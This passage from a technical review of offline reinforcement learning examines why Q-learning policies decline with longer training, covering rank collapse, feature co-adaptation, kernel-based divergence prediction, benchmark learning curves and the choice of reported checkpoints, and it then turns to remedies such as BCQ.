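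On a small grid task with a fixed dataset, the researchers changed only the number of gradient steps per round of targets. The rank fell further with 200 steps than with 10. They also changed other parts of the training to find the cause:

| Change | Does the rank still collapse? |
|---|---|
| Four times as much Atari data | Yes |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead of DQN | Yes |
| Evaluating a fixed policy, with no maximum in the target | Yes |
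| New random weights at the start of every round | Yes |
| Recorded returns as targets, with no bootstrapping | No |
| Exact values of the current policy as targets | No |

These results suggest that bootstrapping causes the collapse, rather than the maximum over actions or a shortage of data. The rank also collapsed when the algorithm kept collecting new transitions, and it collapsed earlier with more gradient steps per transition. In those runs on the grid, the researchers tried to fit the optimal values by adjusting only the last layer. The error rose as the rank fell, so the features had lost information needed for the optimal policy.

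Kumar and colleagues explain the collapse with two simplified models of a network. In one, each round smooths its targets slightly, as gradient descent does when it stops before a perfect fit. Starting from values of zero, $k$ rounds of evaluating a fixed policy give

$$Q_k = A\,(I + S + S^2 + \dots + S^{k-1})\,R, \qquad S = \gamma P^\pi A,$$

where $R$ contains the rewards, $A$ does the smoothing and $P^\pi$ averages over the next state-action pairs. Suppose $S$ shrinks one pattern of rewards to 0.9 of its size and another to 0.1. After one round, the sum in brackets gives both patterns a weight of 1. After ten rounds the weights are about 6.5 and 1.1, and they eventually reach 10 and 1.1. The strongest patterns therefore come to dominate.

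Some of this drop in rank is harmless. Without smoothing, the same sum gives the policy's exact values, and a reward pattern that persists over many steps should have more weight in them. The calculation therefore explains why the rank falls, but it does not show that the policy must get worse.

Their other model is a network with several layers but no nonlinear functions. Gradient descent in such a network strengthens large singular values much faster than small ones. Late in training, the new targets are almost the same as the network's previous values, so the old weights already fit them well. The network can then lose a direction with a small singular value and still fit the targets with little error. The next targets come from this simpler network, so nothing in later rounds pushes it to restore the lost direction, and it loses more directions over time.

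Kumar and colleagues also added a penalty that reduces the largest singular value and raises the smallest. It improved DQN in all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%, and CQL in 11 of 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. In online training, the penalty helped one DQN variant but reduced the median performance of DQN itself by 11.5%. They conclude that the penalty addresses a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

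### How well rank predicts performance

In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) repeated the measurements with a much wider range of networks and settings. When they varied only the learning rate of one algorithm with small batches, networks with higher rank performed better on Atari, as before. With more algorithms and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with a collapsed rank did as well as the best of the narrower group, and some with a high rank did badly.

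They describe up to three phases in a long DQN run. The rank first drops to a low value, sometimes a single digit, within a few updates. This does no harm, because the network is still learning simple behaviour. The rank then rises as the policy improves. If training continues long enough, the rank may fall again, often to 1, and the return usually falls too.

The timing of the phases depends on the learning rate. The researchers trained DQN with 12 learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01. After a million gradient steps, the rank was highest for intermediate rates, because networks with lower rates were still in the first phase and those with higher rates had already reached the third. After 20 million steps, the peak had moved towards lower learning rates. The best number of gradient steps can therefore differ between networks trained on the same data.

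The late collapse in these networks could be traced to their rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. A large update can leave a unit with a negative input for every state. The unit then always outputs zero and receives no gradient to bring it back. Each dead unit lowers the layer's highest possible rank by one, so a layer of 512 units with 500 dead ones has a rank of at most 12. Higher learning rates and smaller batches produced more dead units. Recurrent networks on a navigation task collapsed with ReLUs but not with tanh, which has no flat region where its output is zero.

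A network can lose rank and perform poorly even without bootstrapping. One that only imitated the recorded actions did so at high enough learning rates, although networks with bootstrapped targets did so at lower ones. At the default settings, the imitation network kept a much higher rank than DQN but earned less reward.

The clearest evidence that loss of rank doesn't cause every decline comes from the copied networks in tandem learning. When Gulcehre and colleagues repeated the versions whose target has no maximum, the copies' rank went up, but their returns still fell. Wrong values for rarely recorded actions can explain the lower returns.

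Gulcehre and colleagues think that extrapolation to unseen actions causes the collapse in the third phase, and they found no sign of ordinary overfitting. Their evidence is a correlation between rank and value error, so the direction of causation remains unclear. In their tests on random parts of the Atari data, a smaller dataset made both rank and return much worse. But across two other games, reducing the dataset from 100% to 5% changed the final rank by only 5 ± 8, while switching from ReLU to tanh changed it by 67 ± 7.

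### Feature co-adaptation

*DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) looked at the similarity between features instead. A training target links a recorded pair $(s,a)$ to a next pair $(s',a')$. Feature co-adaptation is a growing dot product between their features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\phi(s',a')$. The dot product can grow because the feature vectors point in more similar directions or get longer.

They compared four methods on 1% of the replay data from two Atari games. The first three rows of the table all estimate the value of the behaviour policy, so differences between them come from the targets and not from the policy:

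| Method | Next action in the target | Feature dot products |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised regression | None; the target is the recorded return | Low and stable |
| Offline SARSA | The action recorded next | Low and stable |
| TD-learning | An average over actions the behaviour policy might take | Keep rising |
| Q-learning | The action with the highest value estimate | Keep rising |

SARSA bootstraps too, so bootstrapping alone cannot explain the rise. TD-learning has the same aim as SARSA and uses only actions that are likely under the behaviour policy, but many of them don't appear in the dataset in the state where they are used. Kumar and colleagues call these out-of-sample actions. Such actions can still be in-distribution. For example, if a policy chooses each of two actions with 50% probability and the dataset contains one visit to a state, the action not taken on that visit is out-of-sample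 there.

The average value estimates for Q-learning settled while the dot products continued to rise, so a flat value curve can hide this change.

They explain the difference with a theory of noisy gradient descent. When a network has more parameters than data, many settings of the weights fit the targets equally well. Noise in the updates then pushes the network towards some of these settings and away from others. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, it favours settings that make the following sum small:

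$$\sum_i \Big(\|g_i\|^2 - \gamma\, g_i^\top g'_i\Big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the value estimate at a recorded pair and $g'_i$ is the gradient at the next pair. For the last layer's weights, these gradients are the features. Suppose $g$ has length 1, $g'$ points the same way with length $L$, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the next pair is not in the dataset, the sum is $1 - 0.99L$, which falls without limit as $L$ grows. If the next pair is in the dataset and leads back to the first, the sum becomes $1 + L^2 - 1.98L$, which is smallest at $L = 0.99$, so having the next pair in the dataset stops the growth of $L$.

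The paper also proves that, with fixed features, linear TD-learning cannot converge if the dot products between the features of successive pairs sum to at least $1/\gamma$ times the total squared length of the recorded pairs' features. The earlier example with values $w$ and $2w$ meets this condition when only the first pair is recorded. The dot product is 2 and the squared length is 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the dot product exceeds the threshold of about 1.1.

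One experiment tested whether rising dot products can ruin a good policy by starting DQN and CQL from a network that already performed well and had small dot products. Both immediately got worse while the dot products rose, even though the training loss generally stayed small. CQL already lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, so overestimation of those actions may not explain all of the decline.

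### What the DR3 regularizer does late in training

The DR3 regularizer adds the dot products to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L + c_0\sum_i \phi(s_i,a_i)^\top\phi(s'_i,a'_i)$$

When training on the game Asterix began from the good starting network, plain CQL's score fell from about 5,000 to 2,000 over 100 training iterations. With the regularizer, it fell to about 4,300.

The researchers trained CQL on three simulated robots for 4 million steps, using a random 20% of an online agent's records. Plain CQL collapsed within about 1 to 1.5 million steps on two robots and oscillated on the third, while CQL with DR3 stayed stable on all three. Varying the strength of CQL's own penalty from 1 to 20 did not prevent the collapse.

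The results for 17 Atari games are harder to interpret because the main figures average the score over the whole run, and this average improves if a method either learns faster or declines less. On 5% of the data, adding DR3 raised the average from 78.1 to 105.7 for CQL, and from 25.9 to 60.2 for REM, a method that trains on random mixtures of several value estimates. The learning curves with DR3 still fell from their peaks, though less than those without it.

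A four-legged robot was scored on a set of maze tasks at two late points in training. The data was collected in two ways, called "play" and "diverse", and each score is an average of three runs.

| Task | CQL, 2 million steps | CQL, 3 million | CQL + DR3, 2 million | CQL + DR3, 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 84.0 | 87.0 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| Small maze, diverse | 45.7 | 36.3 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
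| Medium maze, play | 24.0 | 16.0 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 32.7 | 48.3 | 67.0 | 61.7 |
| Large maze, play | 3.3 | 0.3 | 28.0 | 26.3 |
| Large maze, diverse | 1.3 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Average | 31.8 | 31.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 |

DR3 scores much higher here, but neither average changes much between 2 and 3 million steps. Without earlier scores, these figures don't show whether CQL learned a better policy and then lost it, or never learned one. The robot runs are therefore better evidence that the regularizer prevents a decline.

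DR3 also usually prevented the collapse in rank, although it wasn't designed to. REM was an exception. Without DR3, its rank was high but its features were still co-adapted, and adding DR3 lowered the rank while improving the score. For REM, the dot products were a better warning sign than the rank.

### Predicting divergence from the kernel

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, ask when an update raises its own target faster than the estimate it is meant to correct. They use the neural tangent kernel, $k(x,x') = \nabla f(x)^\top\nabla f(x')$, which measures how much an update at the pair $x'$ changes the network's output at $x$. Let $X$ be the recorded pairs and $X^*$ the next pairs that the greedy policy chooses. For small updates, the vector $u$ of gaps between estimates and targets changes according to

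$$u_{t+1} = (I + \eta A)\,u_t, \qquad A = \gamma\,K(X^*,X) - K(X,X),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K$ contains the kernel values. If $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, the gaps grow.

The example with $w$ and $2w$ is the simplest case. The gradients are 1 and 2, so $A = 0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the gap by 1.08, which matches the 8% growth in the worked calculation.

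In a deep network the kernel changes during training, but in all of Yue and colleagues' simulated robot tasks its direction settled after a while, and so did the policy's actions. They don't know why this happens. From that point on, the theory predicts how fast the values will grow. For a two-layer network with plain gradient descent, the inverse of the gap should fall in a straight line. The researchers fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run:

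$$1/\|u_t\| \approx 0.87 - 0.00144\,t$$

This reaches zero at about step 605, and the run broke down at that step. With the more common Adam optimiser and a three-layer network, the value estimates should grow with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the training time multiplies them by eight. The measured growth matched this prediction too.

The cause is that ReLU networks extrapolate almost linearly far from the data, so an update near the data can have a much larger effect at a distant point. In a two-input example, an update at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as at the updated point. The greedy policy moves towards actions at the edge of the permitted range, where the value estimates are high, and each update to a recorded pair then raises those estimates further.

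This is consistent with the 2019 experiments by Fu and colleagues, in which 0.9% of runs diverged. Their exact updates fitted every state-action pair directly, including those the policy preferred, whereas Yue and colleagues studied fixed datasets with continuous actions. The kernel analysis also leaves out two common safeguards, a slowly changing target network and a limit on how far the policy may move from the data.

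Divergence still occurred with methods that have such a limit. Yue and colleagues trained Diffusion-QL, which combines Q-learning with imitation of the recorded actions, on one of the large-maze datasets. With a weak imitation term, the policy first reached a decent score, but then the value estimates diverged and the score fell to zero. With a strong term, the policy stayed too close to the poor recorded behaviour to solve the maze. Across six maze datasets, the best scores in the original publication averaged 75.4, while the last ten checkpoints of Yue and colleagues' reruns averaged 29.6. The two figures come from different runs, but the gap is much too large to be ordinary variation.

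They also varied the amount of data directly, by keeping a random 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the transitions in nine robot datasets. At 1%, the values diverged for every method tested, including conservative ones, and each method scored only about 50 to 150 points in total over the nine tasks. Random removal is especially harmful because it breaks up the recorded episodes. In a complete episode, the next state has its own recorded transition, and training on that transition corrects that state's value. When only 1% of the transitions are kept, the one needed for this correction is present only about 1% of the time.

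Layer normalization, which rescales the activity within each layer, makes an update affect distant inputs less. It raised CQL's total score from about 50 to 300 on the 1% datasets but made little difference on the full datasets, so how the network extrapolated mattered most when coverage was poor.

Yue and colleagues disagree with *DR3* about the cause. They argue that its theory depends on a near-zero training loss, which training usually doesn't reach in practice. When they added the DR3 regularizer to Diffusion-QL and searched for a good value of $c_0$, neither stability nor performance improved noticeably. DR3 may therefore help CQL on some datasets without being a general solution.

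### Poor targets and long horizons

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) describe another way for a lower training loss to go with worse value estimates in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. They studied online training, where the agent keeps collecting data while it trains. They varied the network's width from 256 to 4,096 units and the batch size from 4 to 4,096 transitions, and set some transitions aside to measure the error on unseen data.

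Larger batches lowered the training error at every network width, but in networks of 256 or 512 units they could raise the error on held-out transitions, an effect the researchers call TD-overfitting. Wider networks could use larger batches before this happened. TD-overfitting differs from memorising noise, because the larger networks had lower errors on both the training and held-out data.

They attribute this to a small network having to use the same features for many different pairs. An accurate step towards the targets for some pairs changes the estimates for others, and those changes enter the next targets. Smaller batches give noisier steps, so the network fits the bad targets less closely. To test this explanation, they trained a second network to predict the targets without letting it influence them. Even a large second network had a high error on held-out transitions when a small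 network produced the targets, but second networks of 512 or 1,024 units could predict the targets from a 2,048-unit network well.

More gradient steps per new transition lowered the largest batch size that worked, so longer training makes this problem worse. But the study doesn't establish that the problem causes the decline on fixed datasets. In Gulcehre and colleagues' offline Atari runs, by contrast, larger batches improved results at high learning rates. Whether a larger batch will help depends on both the learning rate and the width of the network.

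*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports large value errors alongside small training errors in long tasks. Small errors accumulating over many rounds could explain this. In the earlier calculation, fitting errors of 0.01 added up to as much as 1 at a discount factor of 0.99, although the squared training error would be only 0.0001. If every fit overestimates its target by 0.01, the value error is 0.10 after 10 rounds and 0.63 after 100, ignoring the error from the initial values. If each target summed ten recorded rewards before adding a value estimate, the error would approach only $0.01/(1-0.99^{10})$, or about 0.10.

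Poor coverage could produce the same pattern, since the training error includes only recorded state-action pairs. The 2019 experiments by Fu and colleagues removed this possible cause by training the network on exact targets for every pair, weighted equally. Small networks still converged to values much further from the optimal ones than the best fit they could represent. This extra error came from bootstrapping and was smaller for large networks.

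The accumulated error levels off, so it can explain a gradual loss or a low plateau but not values that grow without bound. It may also leave the policy unchanged, since adding the same error to the value of every action in a state doesn't change how the actions rank.

### Which causes need poor coverage

Fitting noise requires some state-action pairs to have few records, but none has to be missing. It can occur even when the behaviour policy tries every action and new data keep arriving, as in the gradient-step sweep. TD-overfitting also appeared while the agent was collecting data, and bootstrapping errors accumulated even when the network saw every pair.

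Effective rank can also fall without poor coverage. It fell in online training and with four times as much offline data, and it can fall in plain imitation learning if the learning rate is too high. Smaller datasets may make it fall sooner, but in the direct comparison the activation function and learning rate had a much larger effect.

Feature co-adaptation and the divergence that the kernel predicts depend more on coverage, because both involve targets for state-action pairs that are not in the dataset. Positivity is not enough to rule out such pairs. In tasks with camera images or continuous measurements, the same state rarely occurs twice, so the dataset usually records just one action for each state. If there are ten actions, the other nine are out-of-sample in that state, even if the behaviour policy chose at random. Whether this causes problems depends on how well the network generalises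 from similar states. Records of those other actions in nearby states can constrain their estimated values, but more records of the same action cannot.

Longer training on a fixed dataset reuses the same transitions, which can also aggravate the causes that don't require missing state-action pairs. In the Atari setup of Kumar and colleagues, online DQN takes one gradient step on 32 transitions for every four new ones, so it uses each transition about 8 times on average. Their standard offline run used each one about 400 times. Part of the difference between online and offline training may therefore come from the number of updates per transition rather than from missing actions.

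## Learning curves on benchmarks

Benchmark studies run several algorithms with ordinary settings on a shared dataset and score the policies at different training lengths. They rarely isolate a cause, but they show whether policies get worse with longer training in experiments that weren't designed to produce a decline. The result depends on the dataset and on which point of the learning curve the researchers report.

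### Two games with different curves

Shi and colleagues trained DQN, double DQN and quantile DQN for 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 steps on records from two games, LunarLander and Qbert. Quantile DQN estimates several quantiles of the return for each action and averages them to get the action's value. In LunarLander, the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently on a pad. In Qbert, an Atari game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while avoiding enemies. The study's version of Qbert gives the learner the contents of the console's memory instead of the picture on the screen.

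To build each dataset, the researchers trained a quantile DQN agent online and stored every transition. The LunarLander dataset has 1,089 episodes averaging 459 steps, and the Qbert dataset has 1,373 averaging 364, so each contains about 500,000 transitions. Each offline run on LunarLander used a random 200 episodes, or about 92,000 transitions. The researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times, including the data collection, and scored each policy on 100 new episodes.

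Every method improved on LunarLander as the number of steps grew, but on Qbert the scores of some deep Q-learning methods fell and did not recover with further training. The comparison also included REM, two methods that keep the policy close to the recorded actions (BCQ and BEAR), and a new method, SEAL (statistically efficient advantage learning).

### How SEAL corrects a Q-function

A greedy policy depends only on how the values of actions differ within each state. SEAL therefore estimates the contrast $\tau(a,s) = Q(a,s) - Q(a_0,s)$, where $a_0$ is a reference action, usually the most common one in the data. The contrast can be a smoother function of the state than the Q-function, and so easier to learn. Suppose the state has three dimensions and the smoothness, roughly the number of bounded derivatives, is 1 for the Q-function and 3 for the contrast. A thousandfold increase in data then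 shrinks the worst-case error by a factor of about 4 for the Q-function and, at best, 10 for the contrast.

SEAL trains an ordinary Q-network $\hat Q$ on one part of the data and uses the other part to correct it. For a held-out record of action $A$ in state $s$, followed by reward $R$ and next state $S'$, the corrected value of action $a$ is

$$\hat Q(a,s) + \frac{\mathbb{1}(A=a)}{b(a|s)}\Big[R + \gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(a',S') - \hat Q(A,s)\Big] + \text{a correction for later steps},$$

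where $b(a|s)$ is the probability that the behaviour policy takes $a$. A final network then learns the contrast from these corrected values. The procedure swaps the two parts, so that every record serves both purposes.

The correction can help with the rare-action problem. Suppose the network has learned the value 3 for the rare action, and the held-out data has 901 records, one of which shows the rare action with a reward of −3. The corrected value stays at 3 for the other 900 records, and for that one it is 3 + 901 × (−3 − 3) = −5,403. The average over all 901 is −3, so the lucky outcome no longer leads the policy to choose the rare action. If the held-out data contained no record of the rare action, the average would stay at 3 and the policy would still choose it.

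Shi and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by small probabilities can give SEAL a larger variance than ordinary Q-learning in small samples, a limitation the figure of −5,403 also illustrates. In most of their comparisons, SEAL still scored higher than the algorithm that supplied its Q-function, often by a statistically significant margin.

### Poor coverage as an explanation for Qbert

SEAL's theoretical guarantee relies on a coverage assumption, A5. Let $p_\infty(a,s)$ be the long-run density of state-action pairs in the data. A5 requires a constant $c>0$ such that $p_\infty(a,s)\ge c$ for every action and state. The correction for later steps weights each record by how often the new policy visits its state-action pair relative to $p_\infty$, so it cannot make up for a density of zero.

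After a referee pointed out the falling curves on Qbert, Shi and colleagues suggested in their discussion that the dataset may cover some state-action pairs too poorly, which violates A5, and that further steps then overfit the data and make the policy worse. As part of this explanation, they conjecture that fewer steps act like a penalty on the Q-function. This conjecture holds in the rare-action example, but only with low starting values.

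The explanation has gaps for these two games. The study did not measure the coverage of either dataset. A rarely explored pair does not violate A5, which only requires the density to stay above some positive floor. A5 also almost certainly fails on LunarLander, because it requires data from every possible state, including one where the spacecraft is upside down at full speed just above the pad. The agent that collected the data took a random action 10% of the time, which gave each of the four actions a probability of at least 2.5%, but only in the states the agent reached. If A5 fails in both games, that failure alone cannot explain why only one of them showed a decline.

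The datasets are alike in other respects. The same kind of agent collected them, and they are about equally large. In both games, the recorded episodes average a little under half of a score near the best known: 118 against 250 on LunarLander and 278 against 586 on Qbert. (This is a rough comparison, because LunarLander scores can be negative.)

LunarLander and Qbert may differ in how well a network can generalise between neighbouring states, and this could matter. LunarLander describes a state by eight numbers, such as position, speed and angle. A small change in them usually changes the value of an action only a little, so a record of an engine burn in one state helps the network estimate the value of the same burn in nearby states. Qbert describes a state by 128 bytes of memory, and changing one byte by one unit may move an enemy, recolour a cube or do nothing. With equally many transitions,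 more of Qbert's state-action pairs may therefore lack useful neighbours in the data. Poor coverage could then still explain the results if coverage depends on useful neighbours as well as the number of transitions, but the study does not test this.

Scores on LunarLander might also have declined with longer training. They were still improving when the study stopped at 50,000 steps, whereas the Atari runs of Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues lasted about 31 million steps. One could test whether coverage is responsible by adding simulator records of the missing actions and repeating the training, as Santos and colleagues did in their small tasks.

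Shi and colleagues also compared the methods on the diabetes records described earlier, which contain 1,119 to 1,288 hourly decisions for each of the six patients. They treated each of the 279 days as a separate trajectory and trained on part of them. SEAL scored significantly higher than the other methods in most cases, but these scores are again off-policy estimates, computed from the remaining data. The estimates use bootstrapping, so their targets include the value of the dose that the policy would choose next, even if no held-out patient took that dose in such a state. A curve of these estimates could therefore rise while the policy gets worse.

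### One policy's data or a whole training history

Two studies on Atari games reached opposite conclusions about standard Q-learning. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) recorded everything DQN agents did while training on 60 games, and found that several standard algorithms trained only on this record could outperform the fully trained online agent. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) collected data from a single, partly trained DQN agent on nine games and found that the same algorithms did poorly.

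| | Whole training history | One policy |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions per dataset | 50 million | 10 million |
| Gradient steps | About 12.5 million, then 62.5 million | 10 million |
| Average uses of each transition | About 8, then 40 | 32 |
| Score reported | Best during training | The whole curve |
| Quantile DQN | Beats the fully trained online agent in 45 of 60 games | Usually below the policy that collected the data |

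The step counts for the whole training history assume the usual Atari settings for online DQN, described earlier.

Neither a shortage of data nor heavy reuse easily explains why the single policy's data led to failure, although Ostrovski and colleagues suggested dataset size as the reason their own results differed. In an experiment on five games, Agarwal and colleagues kept a random 10% of the recorded episodes, or about 5 million transitions, and trained for the full 62.5 million steps. Quantile DQN and REM still performed about as well as the online agent in most of these games. That dataset was half the size of the one from a single policy, and training used each transition about 400 times instead of 32.

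The variety of the data is a more likely reason. The full history covers the agent's play from its early mistakes to its mature play. The single policy took random actions 20% of the time in four fifths of its episodes and 0.1% of the time in the rest. It could therefore take any action in any state it reached, but one random action followed by the usual policy leads to fewer kinds of situation than a history of different policies.

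With 1% of the full history, or about 500,000 transitions, performance collapsed and the loss diverged. The number of gradient steps stayed the same, so each transition was used about 4,000 times. Because the test changed both the amount of data and how often it was reused, it does not show which caused the failure.

The high scores from the full history are also peak scores. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that performance starts to decline after a certain number of updates, and that they ran the policies in the game to decide when to stop. Because they reported the best score, training five times as long could raise the result but never lower it. The algorithm still matters, since offline DQN's median score was 83% of the online agent's with the original optimiser and 112% with Adam.

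Fujimoto and colleagues tested the policies every 50,000 steps and also plotted the value estimates. Drops in performance coincided with periods when the estimates diverged. BCQ kept stable estimates and did best in all nine games, though in most of them it only matched the partly trained agent with its random actions removed. KL-Control, which penalises departures from the recorded behaviour and uses the lowest of several value estimates, often started well and then failed. Its estimates diverged downwards, so a policy can also decline when values are underestimated, and a method that guards against overestimates can still become unstable.

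### Small amounts of expert data

The Atari datasets contain millions of transitions, but many practical problems have far fewer. In *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob, Islam and Precup (2021) trained every method for a million updates on expert data from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets that includes simulated robots. They varied the amount of data from a million transitions down to 5,000, about five episodes.

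All the offline methods did worse with less data, and their ranking changed. TD3-BC, an actor-critic method with an added imitation term, was generally the best with a million transitions and the worst with 5,000. The number of updates was again the same for every dataset size. With batches of 100, for example, training would therefore use each transition about 100 times in the largest dataset and 20,000 times in the smallest.

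To look for overfitting, the researchers set aside 2,000 expert episodes and measured how far the policy's actions were from the expert's. Training on 5,000 transitions gave the lowest error on the training data and the highest on the held-out data. On small datasets, the training error kept falling during training while the held-out error rose. On HalfCheetah, the runs with high held-out error also earned low returns.

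This is ordinary overfitting of the policy. The measurements do not include the Q-function's error. Plain imitation, which has no Q-function, showed the same pattern, so the pattern can occur without bootstrapping or overrated actions. Held-out error is a useful guide to performance only for methods that try to copy the expert. An imitation method that could interact with the simulator had a higher held-out error than the offline methods but achieved higher returns when expert data were scarce.

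*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators* (2022) finds similar overfitting in the Q-function itself. It trains the Q-function with SARSA, so overrated actions cannot enter the target through a maximum. After too many gradient steps on 95% of a D4RL dataset, the Q-function's error on the remaining 5% rises. However, the study measures this error against another network, trained on all the data for 2 million steps, which may have fitted some of the noise in the held-out records.

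### The cart-pole runs in gradient steps

Each round in the cart-pole runs makes eight passes through the data, so the round counts understate the amount of training when compared with the step counts above. With about 53,000 transitions and batches of 2,048, each round is roughly 210 gradient steps. The good policies at 64 to 80 rounds had therefore trained for about 13,000 to 17,000 steps, and two of the three runs declined within 400 rounds, or about 84,000 steps. This is the same order of magnitude as the runs on LunarLander and Qbert.

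Lange and colleagues had already reduced the learning rate to a tenth of its default to delay such a decline. They also trained on all 500 episodes of an earlier interactive run. The best resulting policy balanced the pole slightly more steadily than a policy trained on 134 episodes, with an average deviation of 1.19 degrees compared with 1.22. But training on the larger dataset was very sensitive to the learning rate. It was less stable and produced worse policies at the default rate, while a lower rate or larger batches helped.

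### Which checkpoint counts

A paper usually reduces a learning curve to one number, and the choice of number can hide a decline. For example, two methods might each be evaluated at ten checkpoints. Method A scores 10, 40, 70, 80, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 20. Method B scores 10, 20, 30 and 40, then stays at 50.

| Reporting rule | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 80 | 50 |
| Best level held for two checkpoints in a row | 70 | 50 |
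| Average over the whole run | 42 | 40 |
| Best of the last five checkpoints | 50 | 50 |
| Average of the last five checkpoints | 32 | 50 |
| Last checkpoint | 20 | 50 |

Someone with a simulator might reasonably prefer method A and keep its fourth checkpoint, but method B is probably safer if the stopping point has to be chosen in advance. Only the last two rules reflect A's decline by ranking B higher.

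Researchers have used all of these rules or close variants. Agarwal and colleagues used the best checkpoint, as did Schweighofer and colleagues in their comparison of 150 datasets, while the main Atari results for DR3 average over the whole run. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) counts a lead over other methods only if it lasts for at least two evaluations in a row, so that a good checkpoint is reasonably easy to find. *Goal-Conditioned Predictive Coding for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the best of the last five scores, because a small change in the number of steps can change the final score a lot. It notes that this rule sometimes gives higher results than earlier papers reported.

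Papers that report the final checkpoint come closer to what a purely offline user would get. According to *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), standard offline algorithms rarely validate their policies and often run a fixed number of updates. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a stricter rule. It pools the last 10% of evaluations from five runs and reports the tenth percentile, which represents the risk of stopping at a random moment and deploying a bad policy.

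*Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) cites a 2021 finding by Seno and Imai that the best checkpoint performs significantly better than the final one, and gives noisy learning and overfitting as possible reasons. Part of the gap between their scores comes from chance in the scoring. If a policy succeeds in exactly half of all attempts, its score over 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores averages about 59%, even though the policy never changed.

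In the cart-pole experiments, for example, Lange and colleagues first picked the policy with the lowest cost in a single trial. It needed 59 steps to stabilise the pole in that trial, but averaged about 76 in five further trials. Another policy that had also looked good in its single trial dropped the pole in several of the additional ones.

For the robotics benchmark *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated humanoid robot on household tasks, with 60 human demonstrations per task. They tested about 20 checkpoints per run on 100 episodes each. Their main results average the last five checkpoints, a rule they fixed in advance, and an appendix compares these averages with each run's best checkpoint. The choice between the two scores can change the ranking. When the robot had to move a single plate, the imitation method ACT had the higher peak, at 70.0% against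 67.3% for Diffusion Policy, another imitation method, but Diffusion Policy had the higher average over the last five checkpoints, at 61.7% against 60.1%.

DEAS, the only purely offline reinforcement learning method in the comparison, had the largest average gap between peak and late performance, at 13.6 points. Most of this gap comes from one task, closing a dishwasher, where its success rate fell from 97.0% at the peak to 27.2%. Without that task, the average gap is 6.6 points, close to ACT's 6.0 on the same eight tasks. Noise could explain much of a 6.6-point gap, but not the 70-point fall on the dishwasher task. However, every dishwasher episode starts from the same state, so a small change in the policy could make most of the 100 attempts fail together. DEAS also fits its values to recorded actions and learns its policy by weighted imitation, so the decline is not a clear case of maximization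 leading to unfamiliar actions.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a dozen offline methods after a fixed 500,000 training steps, with ten random seeds for each task. The fixed length prevents picking a lucky checkpoint, and the ten seeds give a better estimate of the variation between runs. But if a method scores 40% at 500,000 steps, readers can't tell from that score alone whether it was still improving or had already fallen from 80%.

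## Trials of the proposed remedies

Most remedies for offline Q-learning target one suspected cause of the decline, so testing a remedy also tests the diagnosis. If the policy gets worse because of actions that the dataset doesn't support, keeping those actions out of the targets or out of the policy should stop the decline. If performance still falls with longer training, either the remedy didn't exclude all of those actions or the decline has another cause as well.

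### Restricting the policy to actions like those in the data

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). In a table, it changes only the maximum in the target, which now covers just the actions recorded in the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a':\,(s',a')\in D} Q(s',a')$$

In the insulin problem, the maximum excludes any dose that no patient took in a given state, so such a dose can no longer be selected because it still has its initial value of 0. If transitions are deterministic and every recorded non-terminal next state has a recorded action, the method is guaranteed to converge to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. That policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset.

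BCQ's rule removes errors from state-action pairs missing from the data, but not errors from rare pairs. In the one-state example, a single record is enough to make the rare action eligible, so its lucky reward still makes the greedy choice wrong.

Continuous actions hardly ever repeat, so the deep version of BCQ trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. In each state the algorithm samples $n$ actions from this model, uses a second network to shift each of them by at most $\Phi$, and chooses the one with the highest Q-value. This is plain imitation with one sample and no shift, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of samples and the allowed shift grow without limit. The target also combines the estimates of two Q-networks, with more weight on the lower one. For example, if the estimates for the next action are 4 and 10 and the lower one has a weight of 0.75,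 the target uses 5.5.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three kinds of dataset on which DDPG had failed. Its value estimates stayed stable throughout training on Hopper, and it matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task. BCQ also did much better than the noisy expert that had collected the 100,000 imperfect demonstrations. Plain imitation outperformed it only on clean expert data.

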